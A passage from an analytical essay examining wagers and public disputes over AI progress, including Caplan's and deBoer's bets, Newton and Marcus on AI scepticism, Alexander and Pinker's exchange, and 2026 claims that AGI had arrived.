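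Caplan suspected data contamination because he had discussed the exam on his blog, though knowledgeable friends assured him that the model had no new training data. He then gave the model a new test, which nobody had done in the dispute over Marcus's old prompts. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90 on an exam from a different course.

"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As in six would be 7/64, or 11%, so on his old view he was very likely to win. After GPT-4's result he put his chance of winning at 10–15%. That is roughly what follows if AI gets an A on nine exams out of ten:

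6 × 0.9^5 × 0.1 + 0.9^6 ≈ 89% for Barnett, which leaves 11% for Caplan.

Caplan did not concede the bet, because he might still get lucky and because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe. This was less gracious than Barnett's early payment, but Caplan was entitled to wait, and he was open about having been wrong. When Barnett marked GPT-4's answers himself for *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he also gave it an A, but he wasn't yet sure that it was good enough to win the bet. By February 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a list on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

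### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

DeBoer wanted to bet on economic figures rather than on what AI can do. *AI and the Economy* (Kling, 2026) quotes his explanation that such figures are more or less objective, whereas terms like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly". He argued that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, it should cause huge changes in employment, productivity, wages or the distribution of wealth.

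DeBoer offered to bet Alexander that the US economy would still be basically normal on 14 February 2029, and defined "normal" with seventeen conditions. Manifold's page *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them. The odds in the table are from April 2026 and come from a different Manifold page, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

| Condition | Traders' estimate that it will hold |
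|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity outside farming has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% in three | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
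| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% | 85% |
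| The median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs has fallen by no more than 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

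DeBoer wins only if all seventeen conditions hold, which Kling said "works against him". How much it does depends on whether the conditions would fail together. If they were independent, multiplying the traders' estimates would give deBoer an 8% chance. If the condition most likely to fail did so whenever any other failed, his chance would be 71%. In February traders and Kling both put it at about 60%, near the top of that range, which suggests they expected the conditions to fail largely together. That seems sensible, since a collapse in employment would drag down wages, incomes and probably share prices.

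The condition about occupational categories is the weakest. The BLS sorts jobs into broad groups and into narrow occupations such as interpreters and translators, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant. It would be extraordinary for a broad group to lose half its jobs within three years, but a small occupation could shrink that much while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include this condition. The forum user zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

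Most of the other conditions are too loose. Real GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, and unemployment could reach 17%, without deBoer losing the bet. The productivity limit is tighter, but it still allows growth of 20% in three years, or about 6% a year, more than double the 2.7% recorded for 2025. Several traders complained that an economy could change beyond recognition and still count as normal. DeBoer replied under Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to set limits that another such disaster wouldn't break. He also thought the whole point of the forecasts was that AI would soon put huge numbers of people out of work.

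That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects mass unemployment within a few years, but it is less clear that Alexander does. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander proposed ten years instead of three, and that the two had not agreed on a bet. DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, the same charge Marcus had made against Alexander over image generators.

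Alexander's published views fit the longer period. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gave a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He also gave a 50% chance that it would take more than ten years after that for AI to actually do half of those jobs, because companies adopt new technology slowly and regulation gets in the way. Adding his two median estimates gives a date in the 2040s. He published these figures four months after deBoer's offer, so they don't prove what he thought in February, but someone with these estimates has no reason to bet on upheaval by 2029.

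Kling thought deBoer would probably win the bet but rejected his scepticism, because he expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. On that view, a win for deBoer would mainly show that three years was too short.

### Whether economic tests move the goalposts

Critics now have an obvious way to move the goalposts. If AI passes a test they said it would fail, they can ignore the result and point out that unemployment is still low.

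Barnett did not move the goalposts. In 2022, before AI had met any of his conditions, he wrote that there was a "huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and having a large effect on the economy. He and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because people who expected sudden change and people who expected gradual change could both accept them. In December 2022 he defined transformative AI as whatever first makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, or something comparably significant, and moved his median date for it from 2070 to 2047. A reader told him that losing the bet should have moved his date to between 2025 and 2029, but this doesn't follow. Passing a test that a technology must pass before it can transform the economy is only weak evidence that the transformation is near, even though failing it is strong evidence that the transformation is far off.

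Caplan used an exam to test a claim about technologies failing to deliver. Readers told him at the time that exam results might have little to do with useful work, and one suggested betting on marketing copy or television scripts instead. He could have taken up that objection when GPT-4 got its A, but he didn't. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a separate wager on whether AI will have changed the global economy dramatically by the end of 2044. He expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet. That view is consistent with admitting that he was wrong about the exams.

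DeBoer's bet is about a different question from the one that divides critics and optimists over deep learning. He himself argues that the internet and the smartphone reshaped society while American productivity went on growing at about the rate of the mid-1990s. By his standard, then, the economy stayed normal even though both technologies worked as intended. If it is still normal in 2029, the reason could be that AI lacks something essential, or that it works well but companies have been slow to adopt it. Marcus's bet with Brundage avoids this problem because a task can count even if nobody has found it worth paying for.

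Bets about the economy may not be safer for sceptics either. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them expecting very rapid progress, had forecast how AI would do in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the gap, but Epoch AI calculated that their forecast would still have been well short with a corrected one. Revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce, so this doesn't count directly against deBoer's conditions, but it does show that even people who expected fast progress underestimated one of AI's economic effects.

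## What critics are said to have claimed

Barnett, Caplan and deBoer wrote down what would count against them. In most arguments about AI nobody does this, so each side describes what the other believes, often from memory. Two recent disputes are easier to check than most, because the critics' own words are in print. In December 2024 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, made Marcus his chief example of people who think that "AI is fake and sucks". Marcus replied that this was not remotely his view. In October 2026 Alexander said that Pinker had doubted further progress at every stage since GPT-2. Newton and Alexander were each partly right, but both attacked a broader claim than their opponent had made.

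### Newton's two camps

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Newton divided critics of AI into two camps. He wrote that people who build or study AI for a living tend to think it "is real and dangerous", and he placed himself in that camp. He described the other camp as outside critics who post on social networks and in newsletters and think AI is fake and sucks.

Newton used "AI" to mean generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and the LLMs behind it. He used "real" to mean an innovation that "will likely sustain a large and profitable industry". His evidence included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year.

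He then set out the sceptics' beliefs as a chain of reasoning and added a conclusion that he called "rarely stated". "This is a view that I have come to associate with Gary Marcus," he wrote. Marcus replied the next day with *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, and a few days later with *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. The table compares Newton's account with Marcus's replies.

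| The view as Newton described it | Marcus's own account | Match |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs can't produce superintelligence, because they predict text and don't understand concepts as people do | AGI needs "new ideas", and hybrid systems in which LLMs are one tool among many | Good |
| Scaling is bringing diminishing returns | He would "bet a lot" on this happening "now or very soon" | Good |
| The limits are permanent, and companies may never get around them | Progress may slow for five years, but not forever | Poor |
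| Investors will probably never get their money back | Hundreds of billions in investment are "unlikely to pay off" | Good |
| Superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever" | "AGI will come, just not soon" | First half only |
| LLMs will soon go the way of NFTs and DAOs (two cryptocurrency fads) | LLMs will not disappear, even if they become a commodity and valuations fall | Poor |

The last row is a little unfair to Newton, because he did quote Marcus saying that AI "will soon flame out". But he also quoted an earlier version, in which Marcus said that generative AI could come to a swift end "at least at current valuations". That version is more careful, because a technology can lose most of its market value and still be in daily use.

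The "if ever" is harder to excuse, because Newton had emailed Marcus before publishing and Marcus had replied that "we will get to AGI". Much later in the essay, Newton used the exchange and correctly reported that Marcus "believes that powerful AI will arrive" and only doubts that generative AI will deliver it. Marcus's reply to the essay doesn't mention that sentence. The only concession he mentioned was a smaller one, "Marcus doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", after which Newton argued that Marcus's work is useful to people who do say it. Marcus compared this to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music. He was right that being useful to people with a certain opinion is different from holding it.

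Marcus's rebuttal also had weak spots. "Of course AI is real," he wrote, citing the speech recognition, satellite navigation, web search and recommendation engines that he uses almost every day, although Newton had said he was writing about generative AI. Marcus did add, more relevantly, that students and programmers use LLMs a lot. But Newton defined "real" as able to sustain a large and profitable industry, and Marcus had serious doubts about whether generative AI could do that. He could easily deny Newton's slogan, which most people would take to mean "it doesn't work", but under Newton's definition he was much closer to the camp Newton put him in than his denial suggests.

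He also accused Newton of not understanding the difference between fixing one published error and getting rid of that type of error. But Newton's essay quotes an email from Marcus that explains this difference. Newton's fault was quoting the argument without answering it.

Marcus made a stronger complaint about Newton's list of things that AI did in 2024, which included speeding up drug discovery and detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He suspected that some of these systems were built for one purpose and used generative AI as one component or not at all. If so, they were poor evidence that generative AI is real in Newton's sense.

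### Who was supposed to be in the first camp

Riley's taxonomy, *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, responded to Newton by describing eight groups of sceptics, from cognitive scientists to teachers. Riley asked whether the members of each group think AI is fake or sucks. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the eighth, which he called the neo-Luddite wing. That group included the journalist Ed Zitron and the two bloggers who write Pivot to AI. When Riley pressed Newton to name some sceptics besides Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI.

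So Newton was describing real people, but only a small part of the movement he was writing about. Riley is not neutral, because he belongs to that movement and considers Marcus a friend. His yes-or-no answers are also his own summaries of what dozens of people think. But he named people in nearly every group, so they can object if he has misrepresented them.

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, was a more sympathetic critic of the essay. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he admitted that a search of his posts would surely turn up some version of the slogan, probably written while he was laughing at a headline. But he objected to judging sceptics by their jokes when they had also written serious criticism.

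Karpf mainly argued that technologies can do harm in two ways. Some work as intended but have unexpected results once they are everywhere, while others never work well enough but institutions come to depend on them anyway. His example of the second kind was ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to locate gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, and a 2024 audit found that it was wasting New York officers' time. Newton's scheme leaves out people who think AI is dangerous *because* it is unreliable, such as those who fear that hospitals or armies will rely on faulty AI. Marcus made the same objection, and gave the example of a system that invents facts and is used to aim weapons.

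Karpf also conceded to Newton that, from a certain vantage point, sceptics had spent years saying that AI could do text but not images, and then images but not video, while refusing to admit how fast it was improving. This accusation of moving the goalposts carries some weight coming from a sceptic, but nobody can check it because Karpf didn't name anyone who had made those statements in that order.

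According to Karpf, Newton still thought the framing was fair when he wrote Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. In his second reply, Marcus objected to two further charges, that the sceptics were intellectually dishonest and that few of them cared whether scaling could lead to superintelligence. The second charge did not fit Marcus well, since his newsletter had been about that question since its first post.

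### What the 2022 essay said about a wall

Newton remarked that anyone who writes about scaling hitting a wall without citing Marcus's earlier predictions can expect an email from Marcus. His best-remembered prediction is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which readers often take to mean that progress was about to stop.

The argument was narrower than the title. Marcus wrote that researchers might already be running into the limits of scaling, and that larger models had started to falter on measures of toxic language, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He accepted that larger models were better at predicting text, but said that this was not the same as understanding it. GPT-4's reasoning therefore bears on his argument in a way that its fluent prose does not.

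In his second reply to Newton, Marcus summarised the essay as a warning that "scaling would not hold" and that the field would need other approaches. This is a fair summary of the argument, but it omits that the title put the wall in the present. In the same reply, Marcus described 2019 to 2022 as a period of "reliable, rapid progress", which ended when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. That was some months after the essay came out, so by his own later account he announced the wall while the field was still moving quickly. He can answer that he was writing about particular abilities and had said only that the limits *might* have arrived, but this defends only the text of the essay, not its title.

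Marcus was vague about when the fast period ended. His first reply dated it from 2019 to 2023, and his second gave both 2019 to 2022 and 2020 to 2022. He was also unsure whether the slowdown had started. He had told Newton by email that the field's central hypothesis was "basically" disproven, but in the reply that quotes this email he offered to bet on diminishing returns "now or very soon" and allowed for a 5% chance that he was wrong. If the slowdown might not have started, the hypothesis had not yet been disproven.

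Marcus's description of what sceptics used to say matches the record less closely. He wrote that few of them would deny that AI improved rapidly between 2020 and 2022, and that none had ever said there were no gains. Nobody can check the second claim for a whole movement, but it is literally true of Marcus. In June 2022 he accepted that Alexander's point that the models kept getting better was true as far as it went. But his verdicts at the time were grudging. In 2020 he and Davis thought that GPT-3's extra data had helped "only a bit", and in June 2022 he saw "zero qualitative change" since GPT-2. Readers of those articles would not have expected him to later describe the same years as a time of rapid progress.

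Revising an opinion in hindsight is fine. Marcus did so openly about Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to, when he admitted that AI had beaten them sooner than he had imagined. But in his remark about 2020 to 2022, he presented a revised opinion as one that sceptics had held all along.

### Alexander's charge against Pinker

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him on social media to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates a spectator sport and asked whether bets should be about "verifiable predictions" rather than an audience's vote. Alexander (2026) replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Much of the correspondence is about whether AI will kill everyone, but Alexander's first argument was about Pinker's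 record of predicting what AI would be able to do.

Alexander wrote that at each new version of GPT, Pinker seemed to have thought it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". His evidence was a screenshot that he dates to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and passages from a 2022 essay and a 2023 interview. The context of both passages is very important to understanding them.

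The 2022 essay grew out of the dispute over Marcus's prompts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had joined an email discussion with Pinker, Davis, Marcus, Hofstadter and Alexander, and offered to publish Pinker's thoughts on his own blog with a response. In his introduction to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), he recalled that he and Alexander had been more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and the other four by its blunders. Of those four, only Hofstadter was also terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

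Pinker first separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI. He pointed out that a machine can match or exceed a natural system and still work differently, as an aeroplane does.

Most of Pinker's evidence was about the scientific question. GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words of text, whereas children speak quite well after three years. Children also need to see and interact with the people who are talking, since the hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up speech from radio and television. And the babble of a half-trained GPT is nothing like baby-talk. None of this depends on how well GPT-3 answers questions, so a better model would not refute it. For the same reason, Pinker saw the prompts written by Marcus and Davis as experiments, which scientists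 are free to replace with more sensitive ones, rather than as a binding wager.

On the engineering question, he asked whether *every* scaled-up GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one. He answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." He thought an enormous training set could at best compensate for the lack of a world model.

In his letter, Alexander says that Pinker "guessed that it wouldn't" happen. This is a reasonable paraphrase of Pinker's doubt, and later results have counted against that doubt. GPT-4 passed the old prompts, and Alexander adds that an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But he chooses a strange example of the blunders, the question about the two trophies on the table, and notes that GPT-4 could add 2+1 "just fine". The newer GPT-3 had already answered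 that question correctly in Alexander's own test of June 2022, so models no longer failed it when Pinker wondered what future ones would manage.

The broader charge that Pinker thought it implausible for AI to get any smarter doesn't fit the essay. Pinker expected "just better and better gadgets" and admitted that the models had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do. He objected to ranking those gadgets on a single scale called intelligence.

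Another passage in the essay is more embarrassing for Pinker. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, because the program was not set up to take in or express intentions. The claim about usage was roughly true in 2022, but the explanation implied that later systems of the same kind would not be much use for such work either. ChatGPT came out that November. By February 2023 Pinker was suggesting that an LLM might draft a will or a divorce agreement and save people an expensive lawyer's fees.

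### Four missing words

That suggestion comes from Alexander's last piece of evidence, the Harvard Gazette interview *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). Alexander says Pinker "tripled down" there, and quotes him: "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's full sentence is "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve."

The last four words contradict the view Alexander was using the quotation to prove. Even without them, the quotation would only express doubt about the *speed* of progress. The word "exponentially" came from the interviewer, who had asked Pinker what would follow if such systems became "potentially exponentially better".

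Other parts of the interview also suggest that Pinker did not think it implausible that AI could get any better. He predicted that as people's feedback improved the systems, "there will be fewer of these clangers", although some would always remain. He also said that for 25 years he had opened his introductory psychology course by demonstrating that the best AI still lacked common sense, and that this year he had been "terrified" that ChatGPT would pass and make the lecture obsolete.

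Alexander describes the demonstration correctly. Pinker asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that there was no information about noon. He concluded that it didn't grasp that people live for continuous stretches of time, because no text it had seen made this explicit. One answer is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the inferences that Marcus and Davis drew from their prompts have the same weakness.

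Alexander could have quoted the whole sentence and still made a good case against its first half. He follows the quotation with a chart of AI's progress since 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has found that the length of the software tasks they can complete grows roughly exponentially. Pinker was wrong on that measure, but the question makes no sense for measures such as a score out of 100, which can't keep doubling. Because Pinker named no measure, his remark could not have served as one of the verifiable predictions he asked for in 2026.

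### The disagreement underneath

Pinker did make a bolder forecast in the interview, saying that we have now, "and probably always will have", devices that exceed people at some things and not at others. He thought the idea of artificial general intelligence was incoherent, like the idea of a "general machine". In his September letter he similarly argued that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

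Alexander most needs to refute this claim, and he has a serious argument against it. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should level off just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one part of an IQ test usually do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. Among language models, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

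In 2022 Pinker had accepted that *g* is a meaningful variable but denied that it is a mechanism. He compared it to horsepower, which can be measured but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison helps Alexander more than Pinker. Alexander needs only a trend like the rise in horsepower, which engineers achieved without supposing that horsepower was a substance inside the engine.

However, the pattern across language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a newer model usually has more computation and more training data of every sort, so its scores would rise together even if its skills were separate. Pinker could accept every one of Alexander's comparisons and still expect some abilities to lag far behind the rest. He would be wrong if a system exceeded people at everything, but his "probably always" gives no date by which to check.

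Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* His first heading, "Really? Really?", is the question Alexander had said he would like to ask after each of Pinker's sentences. Pinker begins with Alexander's own forecasts, and there he stretches a claim himself. Alexander had helped to write AI 2027, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI eventually exterminates humanity. Pinker says that Alexander has given no dates for extinction, but that the authors' "modal (most likely) year" was 2027, about six weeks away. AI 2027 gave that as the most likely year for AGI to be built, and the passage Pinker quotes at the top of his essay puts the extermination in mid-2030. He does mention that the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

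### How a claim changes in the retelling

Newton and Alexander both broadened Marcus's position by adding the word "ever". In Newton's account, superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, "if ever". Alexander's second essay of June 2022, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, had Marcus conclude that "nothing like this will ever be able to imitate the brain". Marcus's *Deep Learning, A critical appraisal* (2018), which described ten weaknesses of deep learning, had argued only that the method needed supplementing.

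The difference matters because the same evidence could refute one claim and support the other. An AGI that combined an LLM with explicit symbols and rules, for example, would refute the claim that AI will never reach general intelligence, but it would support Marcus's claim.

Critics change their own claims in the other direction. The title of Marcus's 2022 essay was about deep learning, but by 2024 he was recalling a warning about scaling. The difference affects how to judge him on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Karpf awarded Marcus a point in December 2024 because, by then, people were hearing that GPT-5 was late and that o1 looked more promising than sheer size. If Marcus's claim was that size alone would not be enough, he deserved the point. But o1 is a deep learning system, and it was a large advance in reasoning, one of the abilities the essay had described as faltering. Judged by the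 essay's title, the point goes to deep learning's defenders. Both readings have some basis in what he wrote, so he needs to choose one and keep to it when the next model arrives.

Marcus has long complained about careless readers. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he wrote that no matter what he said in his lectures, people left thinking he opposed all neural network models of the mind. He opposed only one kind, which had very little built-in structure, and he argued that networks with the right design could follow rules. But in a September 2019 article about GPT-2, he wrote that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, and he made no exception for better-designed networks. Someone who read only the article could reasonably think he meant all neural networks.

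## What critics say AI optimists claimed, and who changed the meaning of AGI

Critics shorten their opponents' claims too. One of their favourite examples is a forecast that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, then added that it might take ten.

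Marcus opened his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" with this forecast and remarked that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. He quoted Hinton's five-year estimate but left out the ten-year one, which still had more than four years to run. Hinton had also predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, not that it would replace them. But he invited that reading by saying we should stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if hospitals will need fewer of them.

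In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His later deadline of ten years has now passed too. Deep learning matches specialists on some kinds of scan, but radiologists do a lot besides reading scans, and hospitals still need them. Critics are right that Hinton's advice was bad. Marcus's only fault was to judge the forecast before that later deadline and without mentioning it.

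Marcus quoted Elon Musk more carefully, at least at first. In an April 2024 letter offering to bet against Musk, Marcus printed the whole remark, including "My guess is" and "probably". Musk thought computing hardware was growing at least tenfold every year. From this he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, and that its total "sentient compute" would exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus said he didn't really understand the second prediction, and put off discussing it.

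In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that AGI had failed to arrive, contrary to "predictions from Elon Musk and others". This omits Musk's hedges and weakens his claim, since he predicted an AI smarter than any human, which would be well past AGI by most definitions. Marcus's summary is still fair. If AGI hadn't arrived, nothing beyond it had either, so Musk was wrong. The missing hedges matter a little more than the weaker claim, but Musk gave no probability, so nobody can say how confident he was.

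### Who believed in scaling alone

A view that Marcus attributes to a whole industry is harder to check. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that "pure scaling" had not led to AGI, and wrote that roughly half a trillion dollars had gone into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

Few people held that premise in its pure form. Nando de Freitas, then a research director at DeepMind, came closest when he tweeted in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that it was "all about scale now". But in the same tweet he listed the remaining work, including safer and more efficient models, better memory and innovative data. He thought solving these problems would deliver AGI, and that philosophy about symbols would not help. Gwern had defended a strong version of the premise in 2020, though he too assumed researchers first had to find a type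 of network that keeps improving as it grows.

Both men thought the field needed no fundamentally new idea, the belief Marcus most wants to refute. So he had real opponents, though "pure" describes them loosely.

Altman fits the description less well. In November 2023 he told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need another breakthrough beyond language models. By January 2025 he was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", though he also told fans that it had not done so (Fortune, 2025). *Forbes* later quoted him as expecting AGI to require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", but not a big one, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. These statements are not very consistent, but he did not say in any of them that more data and chips would be enough.

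The half a trillion dollars of investment doesn't show what anyone believed about AGI either. An investor can pay for larger models in the hope of selling useful products, whether or not the models lead to AGI.

Optimists have made their view harder to test by broadening the meaning of "scaling". In 2020 it mostly meant training bigger networks on more text. Many now also use it for extra reinforcement learning and for letting a model reason longer before it answers. Someone who says in 2026 that scaling worked may therefore be defending a different claim from the one Marcus attacked.

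### Sutskever and Sutton

In late 2025 Marcus began to cite two eminent researchers as having come to agree with him. In his predictions for 2026 he wrote, accurately, that they were "coming out with their own concerns". He had been less careful that September, when he wrote in a headline that Richard Sutton had "gotten off the bus".

Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, never really supported scaling LLMs. He had just told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs imitate people, have no goals in the world and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. For decades he had favoured systems that learn from their own experience. Supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he recommended general methods that improve with more computation but did not mention LLMs.

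Sutton also argued in that essay against building human knowledge into machines, while Marcus wants to build some in. Sutton didn't mind being quoted, and replied on social media that Marcus had been "the first to bite the bullet" and had argued well for the limitations of LLMs. So Marcus was right to claim him as an ally on what is wrong with LLMs, though they disagree about what to do instead.

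Ilya Sutskever more plausibly changed his mind. He co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the strongest believers in large networks. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He said that models generalise much worse than people, and he doubted that making them a hundred times bigger would transform everything. Marcus treated the interview as a vindication.

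A few days later Sutskever clarified in a post that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

The second half of Sutskever's view is close to what Marcus has said since 2018. The first half doesn't fit the image of a wall, and so far it has held up. Williams cites METR's measurements, which show that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. That progress didn't come from size alone, so it doesn't refute the second half of Sutskever's view.

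### What OpenAI meant by AGI

Critics also say that optimists keep weakening the definition of AGI until their own products meet it. OpenAI is the obvious company to check because its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", in a 2023 post about its plans. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes something very similar to the charter. The phrase is quite different from the charter's definition, because a system could seem smarter than most people in conversation and still be unable to do most jobs.

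In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a definition of AGI involving $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AI had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. By that account the companies kept a test of ability, though people often say they replaced it with a test of profit.

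Profit is a silly measure of intelligence, but adding it as a condition made AGI harder to declare. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition could have delayed a declaration for years. That suited Microsoft, which stood to lose some of its rights if OpenAI announced AGI.

In October 2025 the companies changed the process so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, PPC Land reported. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

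If he was right, much less money depended on the word by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and OpenAI's executives could use it more freely.

In December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less". In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's statement nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman was lowering expectations about what AGI would do to the world, and he offered no new test of whether a system was AGI. But the effect is similar to changing the test, because people who once expected to recognize AGI by how much it changed the world would now have to take a company's word that it had arrived.

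### Who said that AGI had arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. He left users to judge whether the model met the definition, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

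Altman said less, calling Astra "a significant step forward" in an interview reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He also told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon, which would be odd to stress if AGI had just been reached. Yet in the blog post *The AGI Inquisition* (2026), the critic Monroe writes that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the release meant we had "entered the age of AGI". The launch reports attribute words like these to Brockman.

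The mistake is easy to make, because Altman had come close before. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) noted. He later suggested that it might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In the *Forbes* profile he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Critics have good reason to complain about this claim, because nobody can check it once he says he didn't mean it literally.

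Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, congratulating OpenAI and mentioning that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, but added that none of this makes the claim false.

The bigger problem with Huang's claim that AGI arrived in September is that he had already said in March that it had been achieved. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) covered the March announcement. TechSpot reported that Huang then pointed to the success of an agent program called OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, he dismissed the milestone as senseless.

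Fox Business also reports that Huang and Nvidia had previously defined AGI as an AI that scores in the top tier on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields. Astra may well meet that definition, and Huang could have made a respectable case by citing it, but he gave no definition. Marcus correctly replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

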